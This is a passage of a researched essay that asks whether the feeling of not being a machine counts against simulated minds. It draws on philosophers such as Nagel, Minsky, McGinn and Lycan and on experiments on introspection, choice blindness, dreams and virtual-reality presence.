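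First-person authority is even weaker about what a feeling consists of. Hauser argues that we are certain we make choices, but not that those choices are compatible with determinism, because we don't experience whether they are. In *Explaining Mental Privacy*, the philosopher Colin McGinn similarly says that he can't be wrong that he has thoughts, but he could be wrong that they are hidden from others. A child could grow up believing that other people see her thoughts, and nothing in the thoughts themselves would show her belief to be false.

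Segal concludes in *Do We Look Material* that we may be able to find out whether we are material, but not "just by looking". We seem to have a height and a hairstyle, and although this might appear to refute the view that a person is wholly immaterial, it doesn't settle the question.

Some philosophers disagree and think having an experience reveals its whole essential nature, a thesis they call *revelation*. H. D. Lewis relied on something close to it in *Some Recent Objections to Dualism*, where he says his case depends entirely on our awareness of what an experience is like while we are having it. If revelation is true, a person in pain already knows everything essential about pain, and since they find no neurons or computations in it, pain can't consist of either.

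The best reason to believe in revelation is that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas a metal can look like gold and be something else. But a feeling might still have parts that its owner doesn't notice. Masley describes another of Dennett's examples, in which someone plucks the lowest string of a guitar and hears a single sound. They then touch the string lightly at its midpoint and pluck it again, which produces a purer note an octave higher. When they next pluck the open string, they can hear the higher note within the sound that had seemed simple. Dennett says they were responding to this complexity all along, because the overtones are how we tell a guitar from a lute. It is therefore risky to infer that an experience is simple because it seems simple, though the example doesn't show that experiences are made of neurons.

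### Caplan and the physics textbook

Caplan objected on Econlib in 2009 that he is more certain of his feelings than he could ever be of physics. He told Hanson that he feels pain, loves his children and thinks Tolstoy was a great novelist, and that physics textbooks contain no attempt to connect these things with neurons firing. He accuses Hanson of looking at the parts of a brain, failing to find pain there, and concluding that pain must be physical. He says that nobody can see pain through a microscope, and that we feel our own pain and infer other people's.

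Caplan is right that he should be more certain of his pain than of any theory about it. But he can't conclude from this that pain isn't physical. A woman may be certain that her neighbour is at the door and have no idea whether the county chess champion is there, even though they are the same person. In the same way, Caplan could be certain that he is in pain and very unsure whether a particular brain process is going on, even if the pain is that process.

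Physics textbooks also leave out chess openings and inflation, which hardly anyone thinks are made of something non-physical. Caplan could answer that we can see roughly how a chess game or a price rise consists of physical events, but not how pain could. That is a good answer, but it relies on the explanatory gap instead of his certainty.

Caplan adds that if we did take neurology seriously, we would conclude that feelings require a biological brain. He says that nobody could dissect a brain and infer that a program simulating it would be conscious, any more than they could infer that the program could, like a real brain, "be poured over a fire to extinguish it." Like Searle's simulated storm, this argument assumes that feeling is like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, rather than like addition, which a simulation can perform. The fact that every being known to have feelings has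 had a biological brain is weak evidence that feelings require one, since every chess player also had one until chess programs were written.

Caplan then proposed a bet. Hanson would give him a reading list, and Caplan would report honestly whether it had made him more or less confident in his own view. If his confidence fell, he would pay Hanson for the time spent making the list, and if it rose, Hanson would pay him for the time spent reading. Caplan put Hanson's chances at fifty-fifty, reasoning that a rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move them. Hanson replied that he doubted this version would work. Caplan was probably right that more physics wouldn't change his mind, since they mainly disagreed about what the physics implies for feelings.

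### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) gives a better reason why textbooks leave feelings out. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. Zoologists can learn how this works, but nobody knows what it is like for the bat. Nagel can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, but he learns from this only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat.

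Nagel contrasts experience with lightning. A Martian scientist without sight could still learn everything about lightning as an electrical discharge, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to people. Physicists make progress by relying less and less on the human point of view. Nagel thinks that applying this method to experience takes us further from what we want to understand, because it is hard to say what would be left of a bat's experience without the bat's point of view.

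Nagel says it would be a mistake to take this as a refutation of physicalism, as readers sometimes do. He calls physicalism "a position we cannot understand" at present. We are like an ancient Greek philosopher who hears that matter is energy but has no theory to explain how it could be. We might still have evidence for physicalism. Suppose someone locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If they know nobody has opened the safe, they have reason to believe the butterfly was once the caterpillar, even if they have never heard of metamorphosis.

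In a footnote, Nagel also suggests why feelings and brain processes seem so obviously separate. We imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state a little like pain, but we imagine a neuron by picturing how it would look. Because these two ways of imagining are independent, we can always do one without the other, so pain will seem separable from the brain even if it isn't. The same would presumably happen to anyone who tried to imagine their own feelings as activity in a computer.

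Nagel's argument implies that it is hard to know what a simulated person's life is like, but no harder in principle than it is for a person with a brain. We couldn't learn how coffee tastes to Beth by reading her program, any more than we could learn how it tastes to a neighbour by studying their neurons. Nagel thinks of a point of view as a type that many individuals can share, which is why we can often imagine what other people feel. If Beth is conscious and her mind works like ours, we could imagine what drinking coffee is like for her much better than what eating is like for a bat.

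But he doesn't help her decide whether that "if" is true. He says a description of what mental states do could fit robots that behaved like people and felt nothing. He allows that such robots might be impossible, since anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences, but he thinks we couldn't discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

### "I don't feel like a machine"

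Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* is about people who connect their minds to a computer network and live partly in its simulated world. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asks in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984) how closely a simulated life inside a machine could resemble ours. He answers that it could be "very much the same", because we are already processes "in machines inside machines". He says that each of us has already experienced what it is like to be simulated by a computer.

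Minsky expects readers to protest that they don't feel like machines. He replies that if you aren't a machine, you have no authority on how it feels to be one. You might answer that if you were a machine, you would at least be in a position to know it. Minsky compares this to claiming to know how engines work because you can drive.

The protest seems to be a comparison between being a person and being a machine, which would require knowing what both are like. Each of us knows only one life from the inside, and the question is whether that life is a machine's. If we are machines, our ordinary experience is what it feels like to be a machine of our kind.

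A story about Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates the same point with astronomy. Futility Closet's *Revolution* (2024) quotes it from a 1959 book by his student Elizabeth Anscombe. Wittgenstein asked her why people think it was natural to believe that the sun went round the earth. She supposed it was because it looked that way. He then asked how things would have looked if the earth had seemed to be turning instead.

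Anscombe writes that she answered by sweeping her arms in a circle, leaning back and looking dizzy. She realized she had never given a relevant meaning to "it looks as if". People who say they don't feel like machines may be making much the same mistake. They may imagine that a machine would feel cold, stiff or repetitive, or would hear a faint clicking as it made up its mind. These ideas come from looking at machines, and we have no reason to think being one would feel that way.

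The comparison with the earth is also less helpful because physicists can calculate what standing on a turning planet should feel like, but nobody can calculate whether being a machine should feel like ordinary life, or like anything at all. A person at the equator moves at about 1,670 kilometres an hour, but the earth turns only once a day, so the acceleration is only about 0.034 metres per second squared, or about a third of one per cent of gravity. The air also moves along with the ground, so we should expect to notice almost nothing.

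Astronomers needed other evidence that the earth turns, since the sky would look much the same from the ground either way. In 1851, Léon Foucault hung a long pendulum in Paris, and the direction of its swing turned by about eleven degrees an hour, as it should if the earth was rotating underneath. Similarly, Wittgenstein's question removes one reason for thinking that we aren't machines, but it gives no reason to think that we are, and for that we need something like Hanson's physical argument.

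Minsky's conclusion is too strong, because even if our brains are physical mechanisms, it doesn't follow that a computer is simulating us or could have our experiences. A person who learned that they were a machine would know what it is like to be a machine made of living cells, but not whether it is like anything to be Beth.

### Why a machine might deny being one

Nearly twenty years earlier, in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky had explained why an intelligent machine might insist that it had a mind as well as a body. He first defined one thing as a *model* of another, for a particular person, if that person can use it to answer questions about the other. A street map is a model of a town for somebody who wants to find the station, but not for somebody who wants to know where the drains are.

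A person answers questions about the world by consulting a model of it in their head. That model includes a model of themselves, which they use to answer questions such as how tall they are. To say what kind of thing they are, they have to describe this self-model in general terms, so they need a further model of it. Their answer therefore reflects how they represent themselves, and it may be badly wrong about what they really are.

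Minsky thinks that our models have two loosely separated parts. We use one for physical matters, such as whether a shelf will hold a vase, and the other for goals and meanings, such as why somebody put the vase there. People represent themselves in both ways, so they say they have a body and a mind. They get confused when they try to explain how body and mind are related, because the two parts of the model overlap in complicated ways.

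A machine with a model of itself like a person's would describe itself in similar terms. A household robot, for example, might have a model that lists the position of its arms, the charge in its battery, its jobs and the order in which it plans to do them. The model would not include transistors, because the robot can wash dishes without knowing about them. If its designers asked what it was, it might say that it was a body and something that had plans. It could not describe the planning part as electronic.

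Minsky thought we shouldn't be surprised if intelligent machines were as stubborn as people about mind and matter. He also didn't expect better science to change how people think of themselves. Chemists still use chemical concepts, even though quantum theory underlies them, because quantum theory is too remote from most practical problems. For the same reason, Beth might accept that she was a program and still think of herself in everyday life as someone with a mind and a body.

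In the 1984 afterword, Minsky explains that our models of ourselves leave out so much because we need to know how to use our bodies and minds, but rarely how they work. For example, to turn left while walking, a person first tips slightly to the left, begins to fall, and catches themselves on the next step. Most people have done this thousands of times without knowing it. An earlier *Society of Mind* version of the epilogue adds that people would not even know they had brains unless told. We tend to locate our thoughts behind the face, near the eyes, but the main visual areas are at the back of the head.

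More information about our own nerves might not help us understand how they work. Minsky asks what anyone could do with a clear view of the trillions of connections between their nerve cells, when scientists with microscopes have struggled to understand them. Biofeedback devices let people see or hear signals from their own nerves, which may help them regain the use of an injured limb. But they learn to control the limb without learning how the nerves work.

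These points weaken the objection considerably. Suppose that machines with models like ours would deny being machines just as often as people who really weren't machines. Bayes' theorem gives

odds after the denial = odds before × P(denial if a machine) ÷ P(denial if not a machine).

If both probabilities are 95 per cent, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A person's conviction that they aren't a machine would then be no evidence either way.

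Minsky goes further and says that a strong conviction about consciousness is evidence only about a person's model of themselves. This is harder to accept, because someone with a burnt hand seems to have the pain itself, not only a conviction that it hurts. Philosophers known as *illusionists* reply that this extra thing is also part of the model. People who find that incredible can still accept Minsky's argument about what pain is made of, because feeling pain gives a person little authority on that question.

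### The headless woman

David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher and leading materialist, described a mistake people can make when they look inwards. *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) takes its name from a stage trick in which a woman sits in front of a black background with a black cloth over her head. Because the audience can't see her head, they seem to see that she doesn't have one.

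Armstrong thinks introspection produces the same illusion. When we attend to a pain, we are not aware of it as a brain process, and we mistake this for being aware of it as something other than a brain process. He concludes that materialism would seem false from the inside even if it were true.

Not perceiving something is good evidence that it isn't there only if you would have noticed it had it been present. If you look round a small, well-lit kitchen and see no elephant, you can be sure there isn't one, but seeing no bacteria tells you nothing about whether there are any. So Armstrong's reply is only as good as the reasons for thinking that introspection would not show us our neurons even if our feelings consisted of their activity.

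### Why introspection doesn't show us the brain

Philosophers often use the firing of nerve cells called C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever physical process pain might be. In *An Argument Against Materialism*, McGinn says that if pain is C-fibres firing, then someone who knows what pain is should know something about C-fibres. But a person could be in pain every day of their life and never suspect that they had nerves, and McGinn thinks materialists have no good explanation for this. He imagines people who feel their pains and also sense the accompanying brain activity, and says they would find materialism obvious. He thinks the simplest explanation for why we don't is that materialism is false.

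McGinn argues in his post that introspection gives us no hint that pain is material. By contrast, people who had never heard of H₂O knew that water was some kind of material thing, and chemists filled in the details. This offers an answer to a reader who objects that we can't see atoms without instruments either, so there is no reason to expect more of introspection. Another reader quotes Armstrong's view that we perceive brain processes only as a whole, in a "gestalt" way that hides their details. McGinn calls this view feeble, because someone who sees a forest without making out the trees still sees something physical.

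This is a fair challenge, but materialists have more to say than McGinn allows. We perceive water as material because sight and touch tell us its position and shape and how it resists a hand. If introspection doesn't measure any of these, it can't present a feeling as material, and it can't present it as immaterial either. Nor is it quite true that pains give us no hint, because a toothache seems to be in the jaw. (The hint is misleading if pain is really in the brain, but it is hardly a hint of something outside space.)

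McGinn considers the explanation that we can't sense our own neurons because our ancestors would have gained nothing by it. He objects that we know plenty of useless things, but we mostly learn those with abilities that are useful for other purposes, such as sight and language. To sense our neurons, we would need extra cells to monitor them and more cells to interpret the results. Our inability to sense them is no more mysterious than a car's fuel gauge showing how much petrol is left without showing how the gauge works.

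This explains why we don't notice our neurons, but not why their activity should feel like anything. McGinn could still ask that second question if he dropped his claim that introspection ought to reveal the brain. He would then be raising the same serious problem as Levine and Nagel, but would no longer have a separate argument based on what introspection fails to show.

Even if McGinn's argument succeeded, it might not weaken the case for simulated minds. His main target is the view that pain is a particular process in nerve tissue, and people who hold that view are among those most likely to deny that a computer could feel pain. If he refuted them, functionalists and some dualists would remain, and many of these think that a brain emulation could have experiences. McGinn says that functionalism doesn't face the same difficulty, because we know from ordinary experience a good deal about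 what pain does, such as making us pull away and want it to stop. But the difficulty may still apply to computational functionalism, because introspection doesn't reveal computations any more than it reveals nerve processes.

The philosopher Galen Strawson (2021), by contrast, denies that introspection misses the physical. He says that a serious materialist must count pains, thirst and feelings of guilt as physical, just like whisky and plutonium. He thinks someone who becomes a materialist should keep their ordinary view of pain and change their idea of what physical stuff can be like. If Strawson is right, people with toothache are aware of something physical. This answers McGinn but leaves open whether the physical stuff in a computer has such feelings.

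### Whether the objections apply equally to people

William Lycan gives a general reply to all these worries in *Qualitative Experience in Machines*. His "goose-gander" thesis is that every objection to experience in machines is equally an objection to experience in people. Philosophers have asked how pain could be physical if it is private, if it seems simple, if we can imagine it missing from a perfect physical copy, or if it belongs to a point of view. Lycan observes that these problems, and several more he lists, are all difficulties for a materialist account of *human* experience. Anyone who thinks machines face a special problem has to find a further objection, based on a real difference between machines and people.

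Hauser answers several objections by pointing to what people and machines may share. If someone says that computers can't have free will because they are deterministic, he replies that our bodies may be just as deterministic. If someone appeals to randomness in subatomic particles, he replies that computers are made of those particles too. He also imagines an android with inorganic copies of the mechanisms behind human feeling. He says it might feel nothing, but we can easily conceive of it feeling something, so nobody can rule that out just by thinking about it.

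Lycan's thesis works well against Caplan's remark about textbooks, since textbooks don't explain how neurons produce pain any more than they explain how chips might. It also works against Nagel's argument. But it leaves out a large difference between people and machines. Each of us knows from the inside that one human being has experiences. Because we do feel, the objections must be wrong somewhere when applied to people, or at least can't show that people feel nothing. We don't have that reason to dismiss them when they are applied to machines.

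The philosopher William Robinson develops this point in his reply to Lycan. He says that when we decide other people have feelings, we rely both on how they behave and on knowing that they are built like us, since the same causes usually have the same effects. Cara Spencer adds that even a small child who knows no biology can see that other people are like her. Lycan had argued that we would believe a visitor from another planet had feelings if it behaved like a person, whatever was inside it. He still thinks so, but conceded to Robinson and Spencer that knowing someone is made of the same material as us would strengthen the case.

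Each person knows for certain, from their own experience, that they are conscious, and each has a living brain. It is reasonable to infer that other things are conscious too if they are similar in the relevant way. Other people are similar in every way that anyone has proposed. A brain emulation would be similar in its organisation, if functionalists are right about what computers do, but not in its material. So we can't use our own case to show that emulations are conscious unless we already know which similarity matters.

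Nor can we use it to show that they aren't. Keith Frankish's *What Is It Like To Be A Bot?* (2018) tells a short story that reverses the usual roles. Vicky, a robotics engineer, finds herself in a lecture hall full of spherical robots with germanium brains. Their professor explains that robots are conscious and that living creatures never were. Vicky says that she is more certain of her experiences than of anything else. The professor replies that she sincerely believes this, and that evolution may have given her species the belief because it makes them value their lives. He answers "So you believe" when she says that only she can really know whether she's conscious.

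The professor asks how a brain made of common carbon compounds could produce anything as wonderful as consciousness, and he won't believe Vicky is conscious unless she can explain how her brain does it. She can't, but she points out that he can't explain his own consciousness either. Later she learns that the robots deny consciousness to a rival kind of robot made of silicon. Readers know that the professor's argument must be bad, because they are conscious and made of carbon compounds themselves. The argument would be equally bad if a human professor used it against Beth. But this doesn't show that Beth is conscious. The professor would also scorn a recording of Vicky's speech, and he would be right to, because a recording isn't conscious.

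The replies to the first-person objection therefore show that people would find the idea of being a machine just as strange if it were true, not that we are machines or that a program could feel what we feel. Premise 2 of the argument for simulated life remains plausible, since it is only that we don't notice the processes that produce our experience. But the replies don't support premise 3, that the right organisation is enough.

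### How strange philosophers find the idea

Caplan also argued in 2009 that Hanson's view "sounds ridiculous to lots of people", and that Hanson's own research on disagreement implied he should therefore become much less confident in it. The reasoning is that if many intelligent people start from different assumptions, nobody should be sure that their own are right.

Many people probably do find the idea ridiculous. Lycan reports that young children deny that computers think, on the grounds that computers aren't alive. But the idea is respectable among professional philosophers. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2020, and about 1,800 philosophers responded, though not all of them answered every question. The figures below combine those who accepted each view with those who leaned towards it.

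| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Are any current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% |
| Will any future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |
| If a digital emulation replaces someone's brain, do they survive? | Survival 27%, death 54% |

The remaining philosophers were undecided, rejected the question or gave some other answer. Overall, more philosophers expected conscious machines than ruled them out, so Caplan can't say that experts find the idea absurd. They agreed with him much more about uploading, which twice as many considered death as survival.

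But neither survey question was about whether an emulated person could live an ordinary life in a simulated world. The question about uploading was whether the original person would survive, and someone can answer "death" while believing that the emulation would be a new, conscious person with the dead person's memories. The question about future AI covered all systems, not just those modelled on a brain. The survey also took place before most people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation, and opinions may have changed since.

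Schwitzgebel would put little weight on any such count, since he says in *AI and Consciousness* that experts don't know whether AI systems will soon have experiences as rich as ours or only appear to. A survey of experts who don't know the answer is weak evidence about machines, but it is reasonable evidence about which views are open to serious dispute. By his own principle, Caplan should be less confident too, since about half of the philosophers surveyed share Hanson's belief that the mind is physical.

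## Experiments on introspection, dreams and virtual reality

To test some claims about introspection, psychologists change something that affects what people do, ask them to explain what they did, and see whether they mention the change. Other researchers put people in virtual surroundings and record how they react. Every subject in these studies had a living brain, so the results can't show that a program would have experiences. But they are relevant to premise 2, that we don't experience the processes behind our experience as what they are. They also suggest how much a simulated world could leave out before somebody living in it found it strange.

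### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgments. In one of their studies, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no. In a similar study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right.

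Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise pairs of words. One pair was "ocean" and "moon", which they hoped would make the students more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

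In an experiment from 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord didn't help anyone. But when he did this before giving the real hint, everyone said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

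Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own reactions by working out a plausible cause, much as a stranger would. They tested this with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of their 152 students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. But 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

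These studies are a biased sample of mental life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics reanalysed one related experiment using different statistical tests and found that its subjects did have some access to their reasons. They suggested that psychologists should ask when people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

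Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied that question with much larger samples, running five studies with 1,144 people in total for *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the first, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and compared them with the stated weights. The average correlation was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It was 0.86 in a second study of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

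People might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an onlooker could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to somebody else and paid these observers for accurate guesses. The observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of only 0.44, and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32.

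This is good evidence that people have some private knowledge of their reasons, but the task made this easy. The experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and later listed the features that could have mattered. People comparing flats also think about features such as the kitchen, whereas people comparing stockings don't think about which are on the left or right. It seems that people can often say which of the things they considered mattered to them, but are poor at noticing influences they never considered. The participants were also much worse at describing how they had combined the features. Only 35 to 47 per cent correctly described the rules of thumb they had or hadn't used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

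### Swapped photographs

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported an effect they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to report 87 per cent of the swaps when they happened, and still had not detected 70 per cent after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by describing features that only the rejected face had.

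*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that other researchers have found choice blindness in choices between consumer products, in moral judgments and in people's reports of their own symptoms. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's reasons were between the reasons they gave for real choices and the false ones they gave for swapped choices.

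But people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), with 64 people across two computer experiments. The computer showed the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

In the first experiment, people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and later identified 115 of the 138 they had not reported. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. One person was visibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures, but then gave reasons for choosing them. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people mentioned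 them.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as the original study had, and its results are less clear. People reported 60 per cent of the swaps at the time but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Their pupils widened even after swaps that they neither reported nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take wide pupils as a sign that people had noticed, but the brain may have registered a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Pupil size can't distinguish between these explanations. They also accept that their results may not fully apply to the original card trick.

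The 87 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often people fail to notice that their choice has been switched. In other studies that Grassi and colleagues discuss, children noticed about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people were more likely to notice a change to an opinion they held strongly. Still, some people seem to have sincerely explained choices they never made, especially when they had little reason to care which face they got.

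### Causes and feelings

People can be wrong about why they like something and still know how it looks or feels to them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what their current sensations are and what they are attending to. A shopper who said the right-hand stockings felt softer might be right about how they felt, and wrong only in thinking that the nylon was the reason. These experiments therefore support premise 2, but they give people no reason to doubt that they are having a sensation such as a headache.

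An older study that Nisbett and Wilson discuss comes closer to testing people's knowledge of their feelings. In 1969 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to do it again. The researchers told some volunteers that the research was very important and others that the experimenter was mostly just curious. Those given the weaker reason did better on the second task, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

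Perhaps their pain had lessened without their noticing. That would make it a little easier to believe in Chalmers's Joe, who sees pink and sincerely says that he sees bright red. Or perhaps their bodies reacted less while the pain stayed the same. We can't tell from the experiment which happened, because the only way to measure the pain was to ask them about it.

An accurate emulation of one of the shoppers should also prefer the right-hand stockings and praise the nylon. If it had experiences, it would presumably know no more about its program than the shopper knew about her brain. It could then be wrong about its reasons, as people often are, without its life being any less ordinary.

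### Dreams that pass for life

Nearly every night, people accept surroundings in dreams that aren't there, partly because most dreams are not very odd. In 1970 the psychiatrist Frederick Snyder described more than 600 dreams that his laboratory had collected by waking volunteers from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Most could have passed for accounts of everyday life, in which people mainly talked to one another in believable places.

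Dreamers accept things that would astonish them if they were awake, such as breakfast with a grandmother who died years ago. Dreams in which the dreamer realises that they are dreaming, called *lucid* dreams, are fairly rare. In 2016, David Saunders and his colleagues combined fifty years of surveys and estimated that 55 per cent of people have had at least one lucid dream and 23 per cent have one a month or more. People usually dream several times a night, so even most of the frequent lucid dreamers usually don't realise that they are dreaming.

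Brain scans show that parts of the frontal lobes that help us reason and check our beliefs are less active in REM sleep than when we are awake. A dream may therefore seem real because the dreamer is a poor judge, not because the dream is a good imitation of life. So dreams don't tell us much about what would convince a simulated person who was awake.

Philosophers have also questioned whether people experience dreams at all, or only wake up with false memories of them. Karen Konkoly and her colleagues answered this fairly directly in 2021 by asking sleeping people simple questions. Their 36 volunteers had learned to signal with eye movements when they knew they were dreaming. Asked what 8 minus 6 is, one sleeper moved his eyes from left to right twice. The sleepers gave no answer to most of the 158 questions, but they answered 29 correctly and only five incorrectly. Some later said that they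 had heard the questions inside the dream, for instance from a car radio. These dreamers kept dreaming even though they knew their surroundings were unreal.

People can also mistake dreams for real events afterwards. This is common in narcolepsy, a disorder that causes excessive sleepiness and makes features of REM sleep intrude on waking life. Donjacour, Wamsley and colleagues (2014), in *Delusional confusion of dreaming and reality in narcolepsy*, interviewed 46 patients and 41 healthy people of similar age by telephone, asking whether they had ever been unsure if something was real or from a dream. To exclude the brief confusion of waking up, they counted only cases in which the person had been fully awake, and they required at least one detailed example. By this standard, 83 per cent of the patients had confused dreams with reality, compared with 15 per cent of the healthy people. Only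 two of the healthy people had done so more than once.

One man dreamed that a girl had drowned in a nearby lake and asked his wife to turn on the local news, expecting a report. A woman who dreamed she had been unfaithful to her husband felt guilty until she ran into the supposed lover and realised they hadn't seen each other for years. Another patient made a phone call about funeral arrangements after dreaming of a death. Such beliefs often lasted hours or days, and sometimes weeks.

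Vivid dreams may not explain why people with narcolepsy confuse dreams with reality. The patients rated their dreams as more vivid than the healthy people rated theirs, and patients in a 2025 interview study, *The burden of narcolepsy symptoms from patients’ perspective*, described exceptionally lifelike dreams that sometimes resumed when they fell asleep again. But Donjacour and colleagues found that patients who confused dreams with reality didn't have more vivid dreams than patients who never did, although this comparison is weak because only about eight patients had never done so. Donjacour and colleagues suggest that narcolepsy may instead change how the sleeping brain stores memories.

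*Narcolepsy and emotional experience*, a review of research on the disorder, provides some support for this. It describes evidence that patients are more likely than healthy people to know that they are dreaming while they dream. So people who are good at recognising a dream while it is happening may still be bad at telling that it was a dream when they remember it later.

The patients usually discovered their mistakes when something in the waking world contradicted the dream, such as when a relative they believed was dead walked in. This suggests that a false event can seem ordinary as long as nothing afterwards contradicts it. A simulated world that lasted for years would have to keep a record of what had happened in it, even if no single scene was very detailed.

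### The virtual pit

People in virtual reality are awake and know that their surroundings are artificial, so their reactions are more informative than a dreamer's. In *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments* (2002), Meehan, Insko and colleagues had volunteers walk around on a laboratory floor while a headset showed them an ordinary virtual room. The volunteers practised picking things up there, then carried an object through a door into a second virtual room, where most of the floor was missing. A walkway two feet wide ran round the edge, and a furnished living room lay twenty feet below.

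Many people were frightened. Some felt dizzy, and some stopped at the doorway and asked to end the experiment. A few walked out over the hole as if it had a glass floor. In the two experiments that successfully measured heart rate, with 52 and 33 people, hearts beat on average 6.3 times a minute faster in the pit room than in the practice room, and the rate rose on about nine visits out of ten. Exercise is unlikely to be the reason, because people moved about roughly as much in both rooms. In a third experiment, ten people visited the pit twelve times over four days. Their signs of stress other than heart rate, such as sweating palms, never disappeared but mostly weakened with repetition, just as people get used to real heights.

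Meehan and colleagues also tried to make the pit more convincing. They put a real wooden ledge, an inch and a half high, where the virtual floor ended, so people could feel the edge with their toes. This increased people's sense of being there, as did showing more images per second, with 30 working better than 20, and 20 better than 15.

A fast heartbeat shows that somebody is frightened, but not that they believe the pit is real. This makes the result more useful for thinking about people like Karnofsky's Alice, who knows that a computer runs her world. If she has experiences like ours, she could still feel afraid at the edge of a virtual cliff.

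### Place and plausibility

Mel Slater, who studies virtual reality in Barcelona, thinks that people in the pit room experience two different illusions. In *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (2009), he calls the sense of being in the place shown *place illusion*, and the sense that the events there are really happening *plausibility*. People who have both illusions tend to react as they would in real life, even though they know that they aren't in that place and that the events aren't happening.

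Place illusion depends mainly on how the world changes as a person moves. *A Separate Reality*, a later review from the same laboratory, explains that what we see and hear has to change correctly when we turn our heads, bend down or look behind an object. A good headset can usually do this, but an ordinary screen can't, because anyone who turns away from it sees the room they are really in. After a brief fault, such as a jump in the picture, place illusion tends to return once the picture settles.

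Plausibility is harder to achieve and, according to the review, usually doesn't return once lost. The virtual world must respond to the person, include some events directed at them, and fit what they know about such situations. In one experiment, a fire broke out in a virtual bar. The graphics were the best the laboratory had used, but people gave some of the lowest ratings it had recorded, apparently because one character kept repeating the same movements. In another study, people complained that no football fan would drink in a bar with that kind of decor.

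People can calmly accept strange events in virtual reality. In a program for treating fear of heights, a whale swam between tall buildings, and people accepted it without comment. In a game of virtual chess, the pieces flew to their new squares when players touched them. One player explained, "In this world that is the way things are."

The review also describes a virtual Dire Straits concert that the laboratory built from video of a real 1983 performance. About half of the 20 people in a pilot study reported unpleasant events that nobody had programmed. Some women felt that men in the audience were staring at them and then looking away, and for some the concert was a nightmare. The virtual audience had at most glanced at someone briefly by chance. People had imagined the crowd's intentions, so the program supplied less of the experience than they thought. But this doesn't mean that a simulated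 person would be content to live among characters without minds, since an hour at a concert is very different from a long friendship.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure any of this. Most studies use questionnaires, which Slater showed can be misleading. He asked people about the "colourfulness" of their previous day, a concept he had made up, and their answers correlated with their other answers as neatly as answers about "being there" do. In a more recent study, 40 people handled virtual cubes that fell normally or floated, and 39 found the normal cubes more plausible. Telling half of them beforehand that they would be weightless made no significant difference to their plausibility ratings. That seems to conflict with the whale and the chess pieces, but the questionnaire included statements such as "I am used to objects behaving this way". *A Separate Reality* objects that this measures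 how realistic an object's behaviour is, not whether it seems to be happening.

### How much detail a world needs

Better graphics seem to matter less than one might expect. In 2003 Paul Zimmons and Abigail Panter varied the textures and lighting in a virtual room with a pit, and found that people reacted to the drop in every version, with no significant difference between versions. Slater and his colleagues later got a stronger reaction when they added moving shadows and reflections, including those of the visitor's own body. Perhaps lighting that changes as people move matters more to them than fine visual detail.

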